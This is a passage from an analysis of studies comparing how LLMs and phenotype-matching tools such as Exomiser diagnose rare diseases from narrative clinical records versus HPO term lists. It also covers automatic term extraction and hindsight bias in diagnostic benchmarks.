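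Reese and colleagues concluded that the manual additions helped but left the prompts substantially worse than the original texts. The "listed" column supports this, since the additions raised the total from 8 cases to only 10, compared with 16 for the narratives. But in the "ranked first" column, the additions raised the total from 4 cases to 8, the same as for the narratives. The differences are small enough that chance could explain either pattern. The researchers said they could not tell whether missing information or a different style was responsible.

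The narrative's lead also shrank from 28 points to about 11 in eight weeks, entirely because the newer GPT-4 did worse on the same narratives. An earlier study by other researchers had reported that GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis in 64% of these cases, so results from three attempts at much the same task ranged from 21% to 64%. The GPT-4 of 2023 is now mainly of historical interest, but the group that ran the experiment used it to argue for feature-based prompts, and their later benchmark of 5,213 patients used only terms.

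### The same hospital records in two forms

Yang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, on 4,306 hospital records of patients with 75 rare diseases. RareSeek-R1 diagnosed each case from the full record and again from a list of HPO terms. To produce the list, DeepSeek-R1 translated the Chinese record into English and a program called PhenoTagger extracted the terms. RareSeek-R1 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 68.4% of cases from the full text and in 19.2% from the terms.

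This comparison favours the narrative in one important respect, because RareSeek-R1 had been trained on many notes written in the same style as the test records. Its fine-tuning (further training on selected material) included 48,852 hospital records from the same institutions, though not the test records. It also included synthetic cases based on terms, but no lists that a program had extracted from translated notes.

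The researchers' other results allow an estimate of how much the training matters. When they put a range of publicly available LLMs through the same two stages of fine-tuning, average accuracy rose by 21.3 points on the internal hospital records and by 8.3 points on RareBench's term lists. If fine-tuning favours narratives by that 13-point difference, about 36 of RareSeek-R1's 49 points remain. The estimate is rough because the RareBench patients are different people and curators had tidied their terms.

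Models without this training also did reasonably well with full records. OpenAI's o1 reached 48.7%, and Baichuan-M2, a medical LLM, reached 43.8%. Yang and colleagues chart the terms-only results of nine LLMs besides their own, but they state a figure only for RareSeek-R1, which scored 19.2%. o1 probably also did worse with terms alone, because matching its full-record score would have put it 29.5 points ahead of RareSeek-R1. On the hand-curated lists of Phenopacket Store, its predecessor, o1-preview, beat RareSeek-R1 by less than 3 points, under somewhat different scoring rules.

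The researchers also measured what each part of the record contributes. In one experiment they gave RareSeek-R1 the sections cumulatively, in the order in which a doctor would usually gather them. In another they started from the full record and removed one section at a time. These are the Top-1 scores, in percent:

| Section of the record | After adding it to the sections above | After removing it from the full record |
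|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | 47.5 | 46.3 |
| History of the present illness | 56.1 | 55.2 |
| Family history | 52.0 | 56.7 |
| Physical examination | 54.3 | 57.9 |
| Specialist examination | 52.3 | 57.8 |
| Laboratory, imaging and other tests | 68.4 | 52.3 |

With only the chief complaint, a sentence or two on why the patient came, the model scored 47.5%, more than twice its score with the standard terms that PhenoTagger extracted. Part of the reason may be that the test covers only 75 diseases, all of which were in the model's training data. A complaint that mentions an earlier hospital's diagnosis would also raise the score.

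Adding test results last raised the score by 16 points, the largest gain of any section after the first. That agrees with the non-HPO analysis, in which scans and functional tests supplied much of the unmatched evidence. The value of family history is less clear, because removing it from the full record lowered the score by nearly 12 points, but adding it to the first two sections also lowered the score, by 4 points.

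The results for the two examination sections conflict in a similar way. Adding both barely changed the score, yet removing either from the complete record lowered it by more than 10 points. The sections may matter only in combination with test results. Or a model trained on complete records may do badly whenever a familiar section is missing, whatever it contains. If so, some of the fall from 68.4% to 19.2% reflects the unfamiliar format rather than lost information.

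### Hospitals outside the training data

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, present RaDaR, a fairly small LLM that they trained on 49,170 published case reports and 104,666 synthetic cases. They tested it on admission records from hospitals that had supplied none of the training material, so it could not benefit from familiarity with those hospitals. If a record named the diagnosis, they cut the text off just before the first mention.

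They compared full text with terms at three of the hospitals, and also ran DeepRare, the tool-using LLM system that Zhao and colleagues built around HPO terms. The measure was Top-5 accuracy, in percent:

| Hospital | Patients | RaDaR, full text | RaDaR, terms only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union Medical College Hospital | 211 | 66.9 | 35.1 | 32.2 |
| Xuanwu Hospital, Beijing | 35 | 72.6 | 28.6 | 37.1 |
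| Xijing Hospital, Xi'an | 27 | 84.1 | 55.6 | 63.0 |

Across all 273 patients, accuracy was about 69% from full text and 36% from terms. Using terms alone, RaDaR was correct for 99 patients and DeepRare for 98, although RaDaR is a single compact model and DeepRare can use a set of tools. Such similar results from such different systems suggest that the input was the main limit on both. However, DeepRare was at a disadvantage because it ran without one of its tools and with only part of its bank of past cases.

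RaDaR was still trained on narratives, so Chen, Zhou and colleagues did not remove that bias. But the model can handle term lists. On the 5,213 curated cases from Phenopacket Store, it reached a Top-5 accuracy of 48.2%, the best of any system in their comparison, including Exomiser. Its weak results on terms from hospital records therefore probably have more to do with those particular lists than with the model's ability to read lists. When the researchers examined individual cases to explain DeepRare's deficit, they attributed it to both inaccurate extraction and details that the terms could not express.

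They also examined which new information led RaDaR to switch from a wrong diagnosis to the correct one. For 113 patients with several visits before anyone suspected the disease, they ran RaDaR after each visit and recorded what the new notes had added. Each additional imaging or procedural finding raised the odds of a switch to the correct diagnosis by 15%, while new symptoms, laboratory results and treatments had no significant effect. Imaging and procedures are also the two largest categories in Yang and colleagues' table of unmatched evidence. However, the 15% increase (P = 0.030) could easily be due to chance, because the statistical model included eight types of change.

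### A comparison that favoured terms

Kim and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They asked GPT-4 and four other LLMs to name the faulty gene, not the disease, and counted an answer as correct if it included the right gene among 50 suggestions. GPT-4 succeeded in 20.67% of attempts with HPO terms and 12.52% with free text. Kim and colleagues inferred that LLMs understand narratives but predict better from structured input, and suggested keeping the HPO as an intermediate step.

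Those percentages leave out attempts in which GPT-4 refused or returned too few genes. If these attempts count as failures, the scores are 18.18% for terms and 11.67% for free text, a gap of 6.5 points.

The larger problem is that the two inputs covered different patients. Kim and colleagues had term lists for 276 people from five sources. They could collect free text only for patients whose cases had appeared in journals, which gave them 125. Most of those came from two sources, the *American Journal of Human Genetics* (AJHG) and *Cold Spring Harbor Molecular Case Studies* (CSH). GPT-4's accuracy differed enormously between sources:

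| Source | Patients with term lists | Patients with free text | GPT-4 accuracy, Top-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJHG articles | 78 | 72 | 0.75 |
| CSH articles | 72 | 49 | 29.51 |
| Columbia University | 27 | none | 27.16 |
| Children's Hospital of Philadelphia | 85 | none | 24.71 |
| One article on the gene *TAF1* | 14 | none | 0 |
| Other | none | 4 | not given |

AJHG patients make up 58% of the free-text group but only 28% of the terms group. GPT-4 almost never identified their genes, apparently because those genes are obscure. Kim and colleagues found that the LLMs favoured much-studied genes. *DHX30*, for example, was the correct gene for many patients, but no model suggested it. The free-text score would therefore have been low however well GPT-4 read the text.

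One way to correct for this is to estimate what GPT-4 would have scored with terms if the terms group had the same mix of sources as the free-text group. Kim and colleagues do not calculate this, but their published figures are enough to do so, provided that the accuracy for each source comes only from runs with terms.

Kim and colleagues do not specify whether GPT-4's score of 29.51% on the CSH cases covers only patients with term lists, but the arithmetic shows that it does. GPT-4 attempted each case 12 times, three times with each of four prompt wordings. The 72 CSH patients with term lists therefore account for 864 attempts, and 255 correct answers give 29.51%. Adding the 49 free-text cases would make 1,452 attempts, and no whole number of correct answers out of 1,452 gives 29.51%. The average of the five source figures, weighted by the number of patients with term lists, is 18.18%, which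 matches the overall score that Kim and colleagues report for terms.

Applying the source accuracies to the 72 AJHG and 49 CSH patients in the free-text group gives

$$\frac{72 \times 0.75 + 49 \times 29.51}{72 + 49} \approx 12.4\%$$

against 11.67% for free text. The gap falls from 6.5 points to less than one, so the difference in patients explains nearly all of it.

The four patients from other sources make the size of the gap slightly uncertain. The free-text score corresponds to 175 correct answers in 1,500 attempts, and 48 of the attempts were on these four patients. If GPT-4 got all 48 wrong, its free-text accuracy on the AJHG and CSH patients was 12.1%, and if it got all 48 right, 8.7%. Terms would therefore lead by 0.3 to 3.7 points. The calculation also assumes that the 49 CSH patients with free text were about as difficult as all 72, which may not be true. Kim and colleagues have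 published their data, so anyone could compare the two inputs patient by patient.

Such a comparison would still rest on few patients. GPT-4 failed on nearly every AJHG patient even when given terms, so most of the information about which input is better would come from the 49 CSH patients. A later test by Kim and colleagues suggests that the choice of patients can matter far more than the choice of input. They searched for gene names to collect free-text descriptions of 130 newly published patients, and accuracy reached 44.4% even though the LLMs could suggest only 10 genes. They suspected that their searches had favoured well-known genes.

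### Which way the gap runs

On the same patients, LLMs usually do better with the narrative than with the list of terms. Scores were 11 to 28 points higher with the narrative for GPT-4 on the journal cases, 49 points higher for RareSeek-R1 and about 33 points higher for RaDaR, but Kim and colleagues' data show little difference after reweighting. These figures use different measures, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. All of the models are older or smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026, which might make better use of either input.

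The near-tie is informative because the free text in that study was unusually short. Kim and colleagues copied out only the passages that described the patient's phenotype and removed anything about genetic analysis. For the AJHG and CSH patients, the resulting texts averaged 160 to 190 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process), or roughly 130 words, while the corresponding lists had 11 to 13 terms. Such a text is little more than the list written as sentences, and GPT-4 gained nothing from it. On the question that Reese and colleagues left open, this suggests that narrative style adds little by itself and that the gains come from what a longer text contains. Some of that content may be hindsight, if the writer already knew the diagnosis.

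RaDaR's 33-point gap is probably the best guide to the size of the effect on hospital records, because the evaluation used unfamiliar hospitals and cut the text off before the diagnosis appeared. The gap includes errors the software made in choosing terms as well as the limits of the HPO, since no clinician chose terms for those 273 patients.

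## How hand-picked terms differ from terms extracted automatically

A list of HPO terms can represent a patient's record poorly because the HPO has no code for some of the evidence, or because the terms are badly chosen. People chose the terms in Phenopacket Store, whereas studies of hospital records usually rely on phenotype-extraction software, which produces very different lists. *A data-driven architecture using natural language processing to improve phenotyping efficiency* (Parikh, Genetti and colleagues, 2021) compared manual curation with software extraction for 52 patients at Boston Children's Hospital, all with a known genetic diagnosis. Curators chose a median of 15 terms per patient, and the software produced 340.

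### What the software has to get right

To extract terms from the invented note about the girl with KCNQ2 encephalopathy, the software must find each mention of a symptom or sign, check whether it is recorded as present, work out whom it concerns, match it to an HPO code and decide whether it belongs on the list.

Mentions of a finding can be hard to detect because doctors often describe it without naming it, as with "floppy" for hypotonia. The system in *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes* (Shyr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) failed to turn "both feet appear to be small" into the HPO term Short foot. Software can also produce terms for symptoms that nobody wrote down. In Boston, some terms came from the names of patients and doctors.

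Some important findings appear nowhere in the text because a doctor has to infer them. Mao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*, describe five patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. From the examination and electrical tests, a neurologist would conclude that the disease had damaged both the upper and lower motor neurons, which is essential for diagnosing ALS. The software could not draw that conclusion. With the two missing terms added, the diagnostic program would have ranked ALS first for one of the five patients and in the top three for three.

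The software also has to detect negation and doubt. The girl's head size is normal, so Microcephaly must not be listed as a finding, and neither must the oxygen shortage that the previous hospital only suspected. In Boston, the largest source of false terms was doctors' lists of diseases still under consideration. One baby was given a term for abnormal amino-acid metabolism this way, when the real problem was high blood fats. *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, a 2026 review, lists timing as something else that needs special handling. The girl's seizures, for instance, stopped about a year before the note.

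Notes also describe relatives, and the software must not attribute the father's history to the girl. This is hard even in carefully written text. *Overview of CHIP 2026 Shared Task 1* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which teams extracted terms from 100 published articles describing 244 patients. Systems were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the software's terms that are right) with recall (the share of the right terms that the software finds). The winning system scored 0.83 for identifying the terms in each article, but 0.71 for assigning them to the right patients. The rules limited each model to 10 billion parameters, so larger LLMs might do better. Assigning terms should be easier in hospital notes because most concern one patient, though they are also less carefully written than articles.

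The right term may not be obvious. "Stiffening" could be coded as Seizure or as the narrower term for a tonic seizure, and some findings have no term. *Refining Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) to enable better phenotype-genotype integration* reports at least one missing HPO term for 36.9% of 111 patients with autoimmune rheumatic diseases.

### What a curator leaves out

Software and curators differ most in the last decision, which terms to keep. The Boston curators were two trained research assistants who read the records without knowing the genetic diagnosis. They picked terms relevant to the patient's overall illness and left out things like a single fever or an injury.

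The software found 82% of the terms that the curators chose, and it found neither the term nor a close relative in the HPO's hierarchy for only 3.5%. But the curators had chosen only 4% of the software's terms. From six sets of records, Parikh and colleagues estimated that 21% of the software's terms were false. Most of the other terms that the curators hadn't chosen, roughly three-quarters of the total, were presumably true but unhelpful, such as passing illnesses or broader versions of a term already on the curators' list. The curators mainly contributed by judging relevance, which they could do without knowing the diagnosis.

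Irrelevant terms can make a matching tool rank the wrong disease first. Suppose a simple tool scores each disease by the share of the patient's terms that are listed for it. A curator picks six terms, of which five fit the correct disease and two fit a rival, so the correct disease leads by 83% to 33%. Extraction software then adds 24 true but ordinary findings, such as cough, rash and jaundice. One of them fits the correct disease and eight fit the rival, which has a long list of common features. The correct disease now matches 6 of 30 terms (20%) and the rival 10 of 30 (33%). Real tools give rare terms more weight and allow near matches, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

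### Exomiser on extracted terms

Yang and colleagues tried three extraction programs on their 4,306 hospital records and kept PhenoTagger because the matching tools were most accurate with its terms. Even with those terms, Exomiser, the most accurate of the five tools, ranked the correct disease first in only 5.7% of cases and among the first three in 13.8%. On 283 records from other hospitals, it ranked the correct disease first in 4.6%.

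To find out whether irrelevant terms were to blame, they counted each patient's key phenotypes, the extracted terms that exactly match a term in the HPO's annotations for the patient's true disease. They then ran Exomiser and their own LLM, RareSeek-R1, again with only the key phenotypes as input. These are the Top-5 scores, in percent, with a last row that weights the groups by size:

| Key phenotypes per patient | Patients | Exomiser, all extracted terms | Exomiser, key phenotypes only | RareSeek-R1, full record | RareSeek-R1, key phenotypes only |
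|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 2,368 | 14.5 | 12.7 | 78.7 | 40.1 |
| 2–4 | 1,675 | 13.4 | 36.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 |
| 5 or more | 263 | 13.4 | 42.7 | 84.0 | 73.4 |
| All | 4,306 | 14.0 | 23.9 | 80.3 | 54.6 |

When given all the extracted terms, Exomiser did no better for patients with many key phenotypes than for patients with almost none. When only the key phenotypes were kept, its accuracy roughly tripled in the two groups of patients who had at least two of them. The irrelevant terms had evidently kept Exomiser from benefiting from the useful ones.

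The researchers looked up each patient's eventual diagnosis and deleted every extracted term not listed for that disease. No clinic could do this for a patient it had not yet diagnosed. The deletions remove much of the evidence for wrong diseases, which even an excellent curator would leave in. The key-phenotype scores are therefore an idealised upper limit on what better selection from the extracted terms could achieve.

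Even under these ideal conditions, Exomiser's Top-5 accuracy was only about 24% overall, because 55% of the patients had at most one key phenotype. In that group, key phenotypes made up 31.2% of the extracted terms on average. One term can make up at most 25% of a list of four or more, so many of these patients must have had three terms or fewer. In the group with five or more key phenotypes, the average share was 13.6%, which implies lists of around 40 terms. Irrelevant terms were the main problem for patients with long lists, but for most patients the software had not extracted enough typical features.

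The pipeline probably explains part of that shortage. PhenoTagger ran with its default settings on machine translations of the Chinese records. It can do better on text written in English, and it scored 0.79 for identifying the terms in an article when it was the baseline system in Zhu and colleagues' contest. The definition of a key phenotype is also strict, since a term one step away in the hierarchy doesn't count.

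RareSeek-R1's 40.1% in the first row is surprising, because one symptom or none is rarely enough to identify a disease. The model had trained on other records from the same institutions, so it may have learned which of the 75 diseases in the test are most common at those hospitals.

### Missing terms can cost more than extra ones

Mao and colleagues tested PhenoBrain, their program that combines several matching methods to rank 9,260 rare diseases, on patients at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. For the same 86 patients, they ran it on terms chosen by five physicians, terms extracted by PBTagger, a program they built for Chinese notes, and terms found by two dictionary searches. The precision figures below are calculated from their reported recall and F1, with the physicians' terms as the standard.

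| Source of the terms | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Median rank of the correct disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | standard | standard | 2.0 |
| PBTagger | 82 | 66 | 3.5 |
| Dictionary search, UMLS | 65 | 76 | 6.0 |
| Dictionary search, Chinese HPO | 55 | 90 | 10.5 |

The physicians' terms gave the best result. Among the automatic methods, the one with the most errors in its output led to the best diagnoses because it missed the fewest terms. PBTagger may have had some advantage, since the researchers had used 40% of this group to develop it.

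Mao and colleagues also ran the full pipeline on 988 other records from the same hospital, without anyone checking the extracted terms. PhenoBrain's Top-1 accuracy was 31.5%, about the same as its 30.4% on public collections of curated cases. The best of twelve older methods scored 29.4% on the hospital records and 25.7% on the public cases. Matching tools therefore don't always lose most of their accuracy when software supplies the terms. The conditions were easier than in Yang and colleagues' test, because PBTagger read the notes in their original language and Mao and colleagues excluded patients with fewer than three terms. Exomiser's 5.7% is better read as the result of one off-the-shelf pipeline than as a property of matching tools in general.

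Good terms can also help an LLM. For 75 patients from the same hospital, GPT-4 (June 2023 version) received either the admission record or HPO terms chosen by physicians. Its Top-1 accuracy was 37.3% with both, and its Top-3 accuracy was 58.7% with the terms and 50.7% with the record. The Top-3 difference is only six patients, so chance could explain it. Still, GPT-4 did no worse with the physicians' terms than with the record, whereas RareSeek-R1 scored 49 points lower when software extracted the terms. A physician's list may state conclusions, such as damage to both upper and lower motor neurons, that an LLM would otherwise have to draw from the notes.

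### When DNA data are available

Laboratories seldom run Exomiser on terms alone. When given sequence data, Exomiser first removes variants that are too common or don't fit the expected inheritance, which leaves fewer candidates to rank using the patient's terms (*Phenotype-aware prioritisation of rare Mendelian disease variants*). For 147 patients with both records and sequence data, Yang and colleagues found that adding the variants raised Exomiser's Top-1 accuracy from 12.9% to 40.8%.

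*Artificial intelligence enables comprehensive genome interpretation and nomination of candidate diagnoses* (De La Vega, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021) tested GEM, a commercial program that ranks genes using DNA data and HPO terms. The 119 patients were mostly newborns in intensive care, and all had a known genetic diagnosis. Clinicians had listed an average of 4 terms per patient, while software extracted an average of 177. The median rank of the correct gene did not differ significantly between the two lists, and GEM ranked that gene first or second in more than 90% of cases with either one. GEM was slightly better at picking the exact disease when it used the extracted terms.

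When the researchers then shuffled the extracted terms among the patients at random, the correct gene still ranked in the first ten in 98% of cases. GEM's confidence scores fell, and several cases would have dropped below the threshold for review, but the ranking barely depended on whether the terms were right. ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants, already listed about 70% of the variants responsible as harmful or probably harmful. The study shows that extraction has little effect on the ranking when the genetic data are almost enough to identify the gene, but it does not show that extracted terms are as good as curated ones.

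The DNA evidence was less decisive for the Boston patients, who had joined a research programme after earlier genetic tests had found nothing. Their gene rankings depended more on the phenotype score than on the variant score. Exomiser reported the responsible variant for 45 of the 52 patients. Among those 45, it ranked the correct gene in the top five for 46.7% with the curators' terms and 22.2% with the extracted terms.

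Parikh and colleagues then tried to imitate the curators automatically. Their filter keeps terms that recur often in the record, are specific enough to sit deep in the HPO's hierarchy, and belong to the few body systems the record mentions most. They tested 294 combinations of settings. The best combination for the first five genes raised the score with extracted terms to 51.1%, slightly above the curators' result, but they measured this on the same patients they had used to choose it.

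The method was tested on 12 new patients. A reviewer would check the first five genes under one setting, then the first 20 under another, then the first 50 using the average of all settings. The correct gene turned up for 11 of the 12, hence the paper's claim that extraction was sufficient in 92% of cases. Without the filter, extraction succeeded for 9. The curators' terms also put the correct gene in the first 50 for 11 patients. The criterion is generous, since only one patient's gene was among the first five. With so few patients, a 95% confidence interval for the 92% runs from about 62% to nearly 100%.

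### Two systems from 2026

Newer systems copy the curator's selection more directly. In RARE-PHENIX, built by Shyr and colleagues, an LLM marks the findings in each note. A search retrieves the ten HPO terms most similar to each finding, and an LLM picks the best one or none. A ranking model then puts the most informative terms first. It learned which terms clinicians prefer from their lists for 2,671 patients in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people whose conditions remained undiagnosed after earlier investigations.

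The test used 16,357 notes on 143 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which had supplied no training data. All the notes were written before the network began its own evaluation. The similarity between the 50 top-ranked terms and the clinicians' own lists was about 0.70 (on a scale from 0 to 1). It was 0.58 for PhenoBERT, an older extraction program whose terms went through the same ranking model. With the best LLM, the matching step raised precision from 0.25 to 0.43 and left recall at about 0.7. Ranking helped most at the top of the list, where it raised the precision of the first ten terms by 11 to 14 points over a random order.

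Clinicians reviewed 271 terms that the software had missed and classed only 3% as true extraction errors. They attributed the rest to the notes, which often described a finding indirectly or left out something a doctor had seen. This is generous to the software, because a finding it fails to recognise in indirect wording is still missing from the list. A larger limitation is that the study measured agreement with clinicians, not diagnosis. In Mao and colleagues' comparison, a less precise list led to better diagnoses, so agreement may not show how useful a list is.

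*Pheno+* (2026) describes a system at the University of Utah in which a doctor makes the final selection of terms. The doctor chooses the relevant notes from the patient's record, and an extraction program called ClinPhen proposes terms and displays the sentence behind each one. The doctor then deletes the wrong terms and adds any that are missing. In eight cases, a neonatologist used both the software and the usual method, in which a molecular geneticist turns the doctor's summary into terms. The software cut total staff time from 31.1 to 10.5 minutes per case and raised the number of terms from 16.4 to 31.4. The doctor deleted an average of 21.9 proposed terms per case, at least 40% of ClinPhen's proposals.

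The same neonatologist then used the software for 17 other babies with known genetic diagnoses, working only from notes that predated the diagnosis. With those terms and the DNA data, Exomiser ranked the correct gene first for all 17, compared with 11 when it had the DNA data alone. Exomiser was not run with ClinPhen's unreviewed terms, so the result shows that reviewed terms help but not how much the review adds. The doctor may also have known how the cases turned out, so hindsight could have influenced the choice of terms even though the notes were early.

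### Opposite changes in the two kinds of program

The contrast between matching tools and LLMs is widest in Yang and colleagues' own results. These are Top-1 scores, in percent, with RareSeek-R1 working from memory and Exomiser without DNA data:

| Test set | Patients | Input | Exomiser | RareSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenopacket Store | 5,213 | curated terms for both | 27.0 | 21.0 |
| RareBench | 1,197 | curated terms for both | 23.2 | 39.2 |
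| Hospital records | 4,306 | extracted terms for Exomiser, full text for RareSeek-R1 | 5.7 | 68.4 |

The first Exomiser figure depends on the scoring, since Reese and colleagues obtained 35.5% on the same cases. Both figures are far above 5.7%.

Exomiser's score falls on the hospital records because its input list of terms is worse and it cannot use the notes to fill the gaps. It may also lose the advantage it gets when cases come from the same articles as the disease annotations. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) also defines this overlap, which ordinary hospital records should largely lack.

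RareSeek-R1's score rises because its input contains more information. Extracted terms alone did not help, since it scored 19.2% with them and 21.0% on Phenopacket Store. The other 49 points came from the full text, which includes evidence that has no HPO code and lets the model select the relevant findings, as a curator would, while it makes the diagnosis.

The test sets also contain different patients, which alone can change the scores substantially. RareSeek-R1 scored 6 points below Exomiser on Phenopacket Store and 16 points above it on RareBench, although both programs received curated terms on both test sets. More than half of the RareBench patients have inherited metabolic diseases. The hospital records cover only 75 diseases, compared with 378 in Phenopacket Store, and come from institutions that also supplied training records for RareSeek-R1.

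The 147 patients with sequence data provide a check on this, because they came from the same Guangzhou hospital as the 4,306 records but had 109 different diseases between them. The LLM, RareSeek-R1, scored 31.2% on their full records, which put it 18 points ahead of Exomiser's 12.9% on terms alone, rather than 63.

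## Case texts written after the diagnosis was known

RareSeek-R1 scored 49 points higher on full hospital records than on extracted terms. Part of that advantage may come from details that the writer included only because they already knew the diagnosis. Term lists can contain such details too, but a full narrative is still not necessarily a more valid test.

The girl with KCNQ2 encephalopathy shows how hindsight can shape a case report. In the note from 14 months, her father's seizures appear near the end, after her head size and before the previous hospital's suspicion of oxygen shortage. If a doctor wrote up her case for a journal after the genetic result, the report would probably open with newborn seizures in two generations and the quick response to carbamazepine, use the specialist name for the father's condition, and leave out the oxygen shortage as a false lead. The facts would be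 the same, but the doctor would have used the diagnosis to decide which ones to include, which to put first and how precisely to name them.

Discharge summaries have the same problem to a lesser degree. The doctor writes the summary at the end of the stay, when the diagnosis is usually settled, and describes the admission with that diagnosis in mind.

A curator who has read the genetic report makes similar choices on a smaller scale. The curator includes burst suppression because it fits the diagnosis, may leave out slow feeding, and lists features that took a year to appear together with those from the first week. *One Score, Two Decisions* suggests that this may inflate matching programs' scores, because terms chosen after the diagnosis are more complete and precise than those from a real work-up. As a check, the study deleted a share of each patient's terms and reran a matching program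 and an LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the tenth of cases where the matching program was most confident, it was right 62.4% of the time with 30% of the terms deleted and 39.8% with half deleted. The LLM, scored under a looser rule, fell from 21.5% to 12.9%. Both lost more than a third of their accuracy, so completeness matters to both kinds of program. Deleting terms imitates an incomplete work-up, but not one that also contains misleading findings.

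The disease files that matching tools use can have a related problem, since their curators may have drawn on the article that describes the test patient. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (2026) measured the effect with dated releases of the HPO annotations. For the same patient and release, diagnostic performance fell sharply when evidence from that patient's own case report was removed. Neither removing evidence for competing diseases nor adding made-up symptoms had this effect. The correction can remove too much, because other sources may support some of the deleted facts. *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* makes a similar correction for Phenopacket Store, but it cannot remove what the LLMs learned from the same articles in training.

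### One admission, four descriptions

The most direct measurement of hindsight in narratives comes from common diseases. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) presents HindAudit, an audit that uses MIMIC-IV, a large set of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. The audit covers 27,489 emergency admissions in the 50 most frequent diagnosis groups, such as heart failure, pulmonary embolism and intestinal obstruction. It excludes transfers and other admissions where the doctors probably knew the diagnosis before the patient arrived.

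For each patient they prepared four descriptions of the same admission:

- The shortest gives only the patient's sex and chief complaint.
- The presentation-time record adds what the triage nurse wrote down on arrival (vital signs, pain score and urgency), along with allergies, past illnesses and family history.
- The benchmark-style summary is an LLM's account of the patient's condition before reaching hospital. The LLM followed instructions copied from DiagGym, an existing benchmark, which forbid it to mention or imply a diagnosis. A second check then rejected any summary that named the diagnosis.
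- The discharge history is the part of the discharge summary that comes before the physical examination.

Four LLMs with downloadable weights (three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Phi-4) read one description at a time and ranked the 50 diagnosis groups. A random guess would be right 2% of the time. These are the average Top-1 scores, in percent:

| Description | Main test (1,053 patients) | Same patients, diagnosis words deleted | Replication (1,091 other patients) |
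|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and chief complaint | 25.2 | 20.1 | 23.5 |
| Presentation-time record | 25.4 | 21.4 | 25.0 |
| Benchmark-style summary | 39.7 | 36.1 | 36.2 |
| Discharge history | 45.3 | 41.7 | 43.1 |

Scores were 14.2 points higher with the summary than with the presentation-time record, and 19.8 points higher with the discharge history. Every model gained at least 12 points from the summary. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers added later, gained 16.7.

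The researchers found this result while exploring, after several planned tests had found nothing. Because a pattern found that way can easily be a fluke, they wrote down a rule before running the models on a new group of patients, requiring both gaps to be statistically significant and at least 5 points wide. The gaps were 11.1 and 18.1 points. The replication makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't show that the result holds for records elsewhere, because the new patients came from the same hospital and the same selection process.

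Another possibility is that LLMs do better with prose than with a triage form. To test this, Zhu and colleagues had the LLM that wrote the summaries rewrite the presentation-time record as a narrative, under the same instructions. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points. Like the near-tie in Kim and colleagues' data, this suggests that the extra content matters much more than the narrative style.

The wording of the prompt mattered more. Rephrasing the question for one of the models shrank its gap to 10.0 points for the summary and 7.1 points for the discharge history. The gap stayed in the same direction, but its exact size is not very reliable.

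The gains were largest for conditions that doctors usually confirm with a scan or a procedure. The summary added 48 points for intestinal obstruction, 45 for abdominal hernia and 34 for strokes caused by a blocked artery. It added nothing for groups that are themselves symptoms, such as headache or nausea and vomiting. With only 10 to 31 patients in each group, the individual figures are rough. Still, hindsight would produce this pattern, because between a patient's arrival and the writing of the discharge summary, doctors learn far more about a patient with an obstructed bowel than about one with a headache.

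### What happens when the program can order tests

Zhu and colleagues also tested six LLMs as interactive agents. Each agent read one of the descriptions, chose up to eight examinations, received the real results and then gave a diagnosis. On average, the agents scored 30.7% from the presentation-time record, 37.9% from the summary and 43.2% from the discharge history.

Four of these models also took the first test, so their scores with and without examinations can be compared. When they started from the presentation-time record, they averaged 25.4% without examinations and 30.8% with them. When they started from the summary, they averaged 39.7% without examinations and 38.3% with them. Real test results helped only when the models started from the sparser record, most likely because the summary already contained much of what the tests would have revealed.

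The six agents ranked almost the same on the summary as on the presentation-time record. Only one of the fifteen pairs swapped places, and those two agents were within 3 points of each other in both cases. A benchmark written with hindsight might therefore still identify the best of several LLMs, though its scores would be too high to predict performance on a ward. The result doesn't show that such a benchmark can fairly compare an LLM with a matching tool, because all six agents read the same text and could use its clues, whereas a matching tool receives only terms.

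Benchmark designers have worried more about hindsight entering through simulated test results. Patient records lack results for tests that nobody ran, so in interactive benchmarks a second LLM invents them, often with access to the final diagnosis. The audit compared five such simulators with and without the diagnosis, and access to it made the invented laboratory results at most 1.4 points more useful for guessing the disease. But in an exploratory analysis of eight conditions that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests, one agent scored 4 points higher when the simulator had the diagnosis and the retrospective history than when it had only the chief complaint. The audit didn't cover scans or biopsy reports, where free wording leaves more room to hint at the diagnosis.

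### How much of the gap is hindsight

Zhu and colleagues call their gap an upper bound on the effect of hindsight because MIMIC-IV doesn't contain emergency doctors' notes. These notes, normally written within hours, record how the problem began, how it has changed and what the patient has been taking. Without them, the presentation-time record has no account of the present illness.

An invented case of a 68-year-old woman illustrates the problem. Her record at presentation lists weakness, a fast pulse, low blood pressure, and a history of high blood pressure and arthritis. The summary written from her discharge record adds two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen for knee pain, which together point strongly to bleeding in the gut. A competent doctor would probably have learned both facts in the first ten minutes, but she may have mentioned the stools only on the second day, after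 a blood test prompted someone to ask. The summary doesn't show which happened. The extra accuracy a model gains from the summary is legitimate and would carry over to the clinic if both facts were known at the start, but it is hindsight if the stools came up only later.

The bound is not perfectly strict, because the presentation-time record may also contain some hindsight. The past illnesses and family history in it come from the discharge summary, and 32% of these records contain a word for the diagnosis, sometimes because the patient had long had the condition. This probably matters little, since the models did no better with those sections than with the sex and chief complaint alone.

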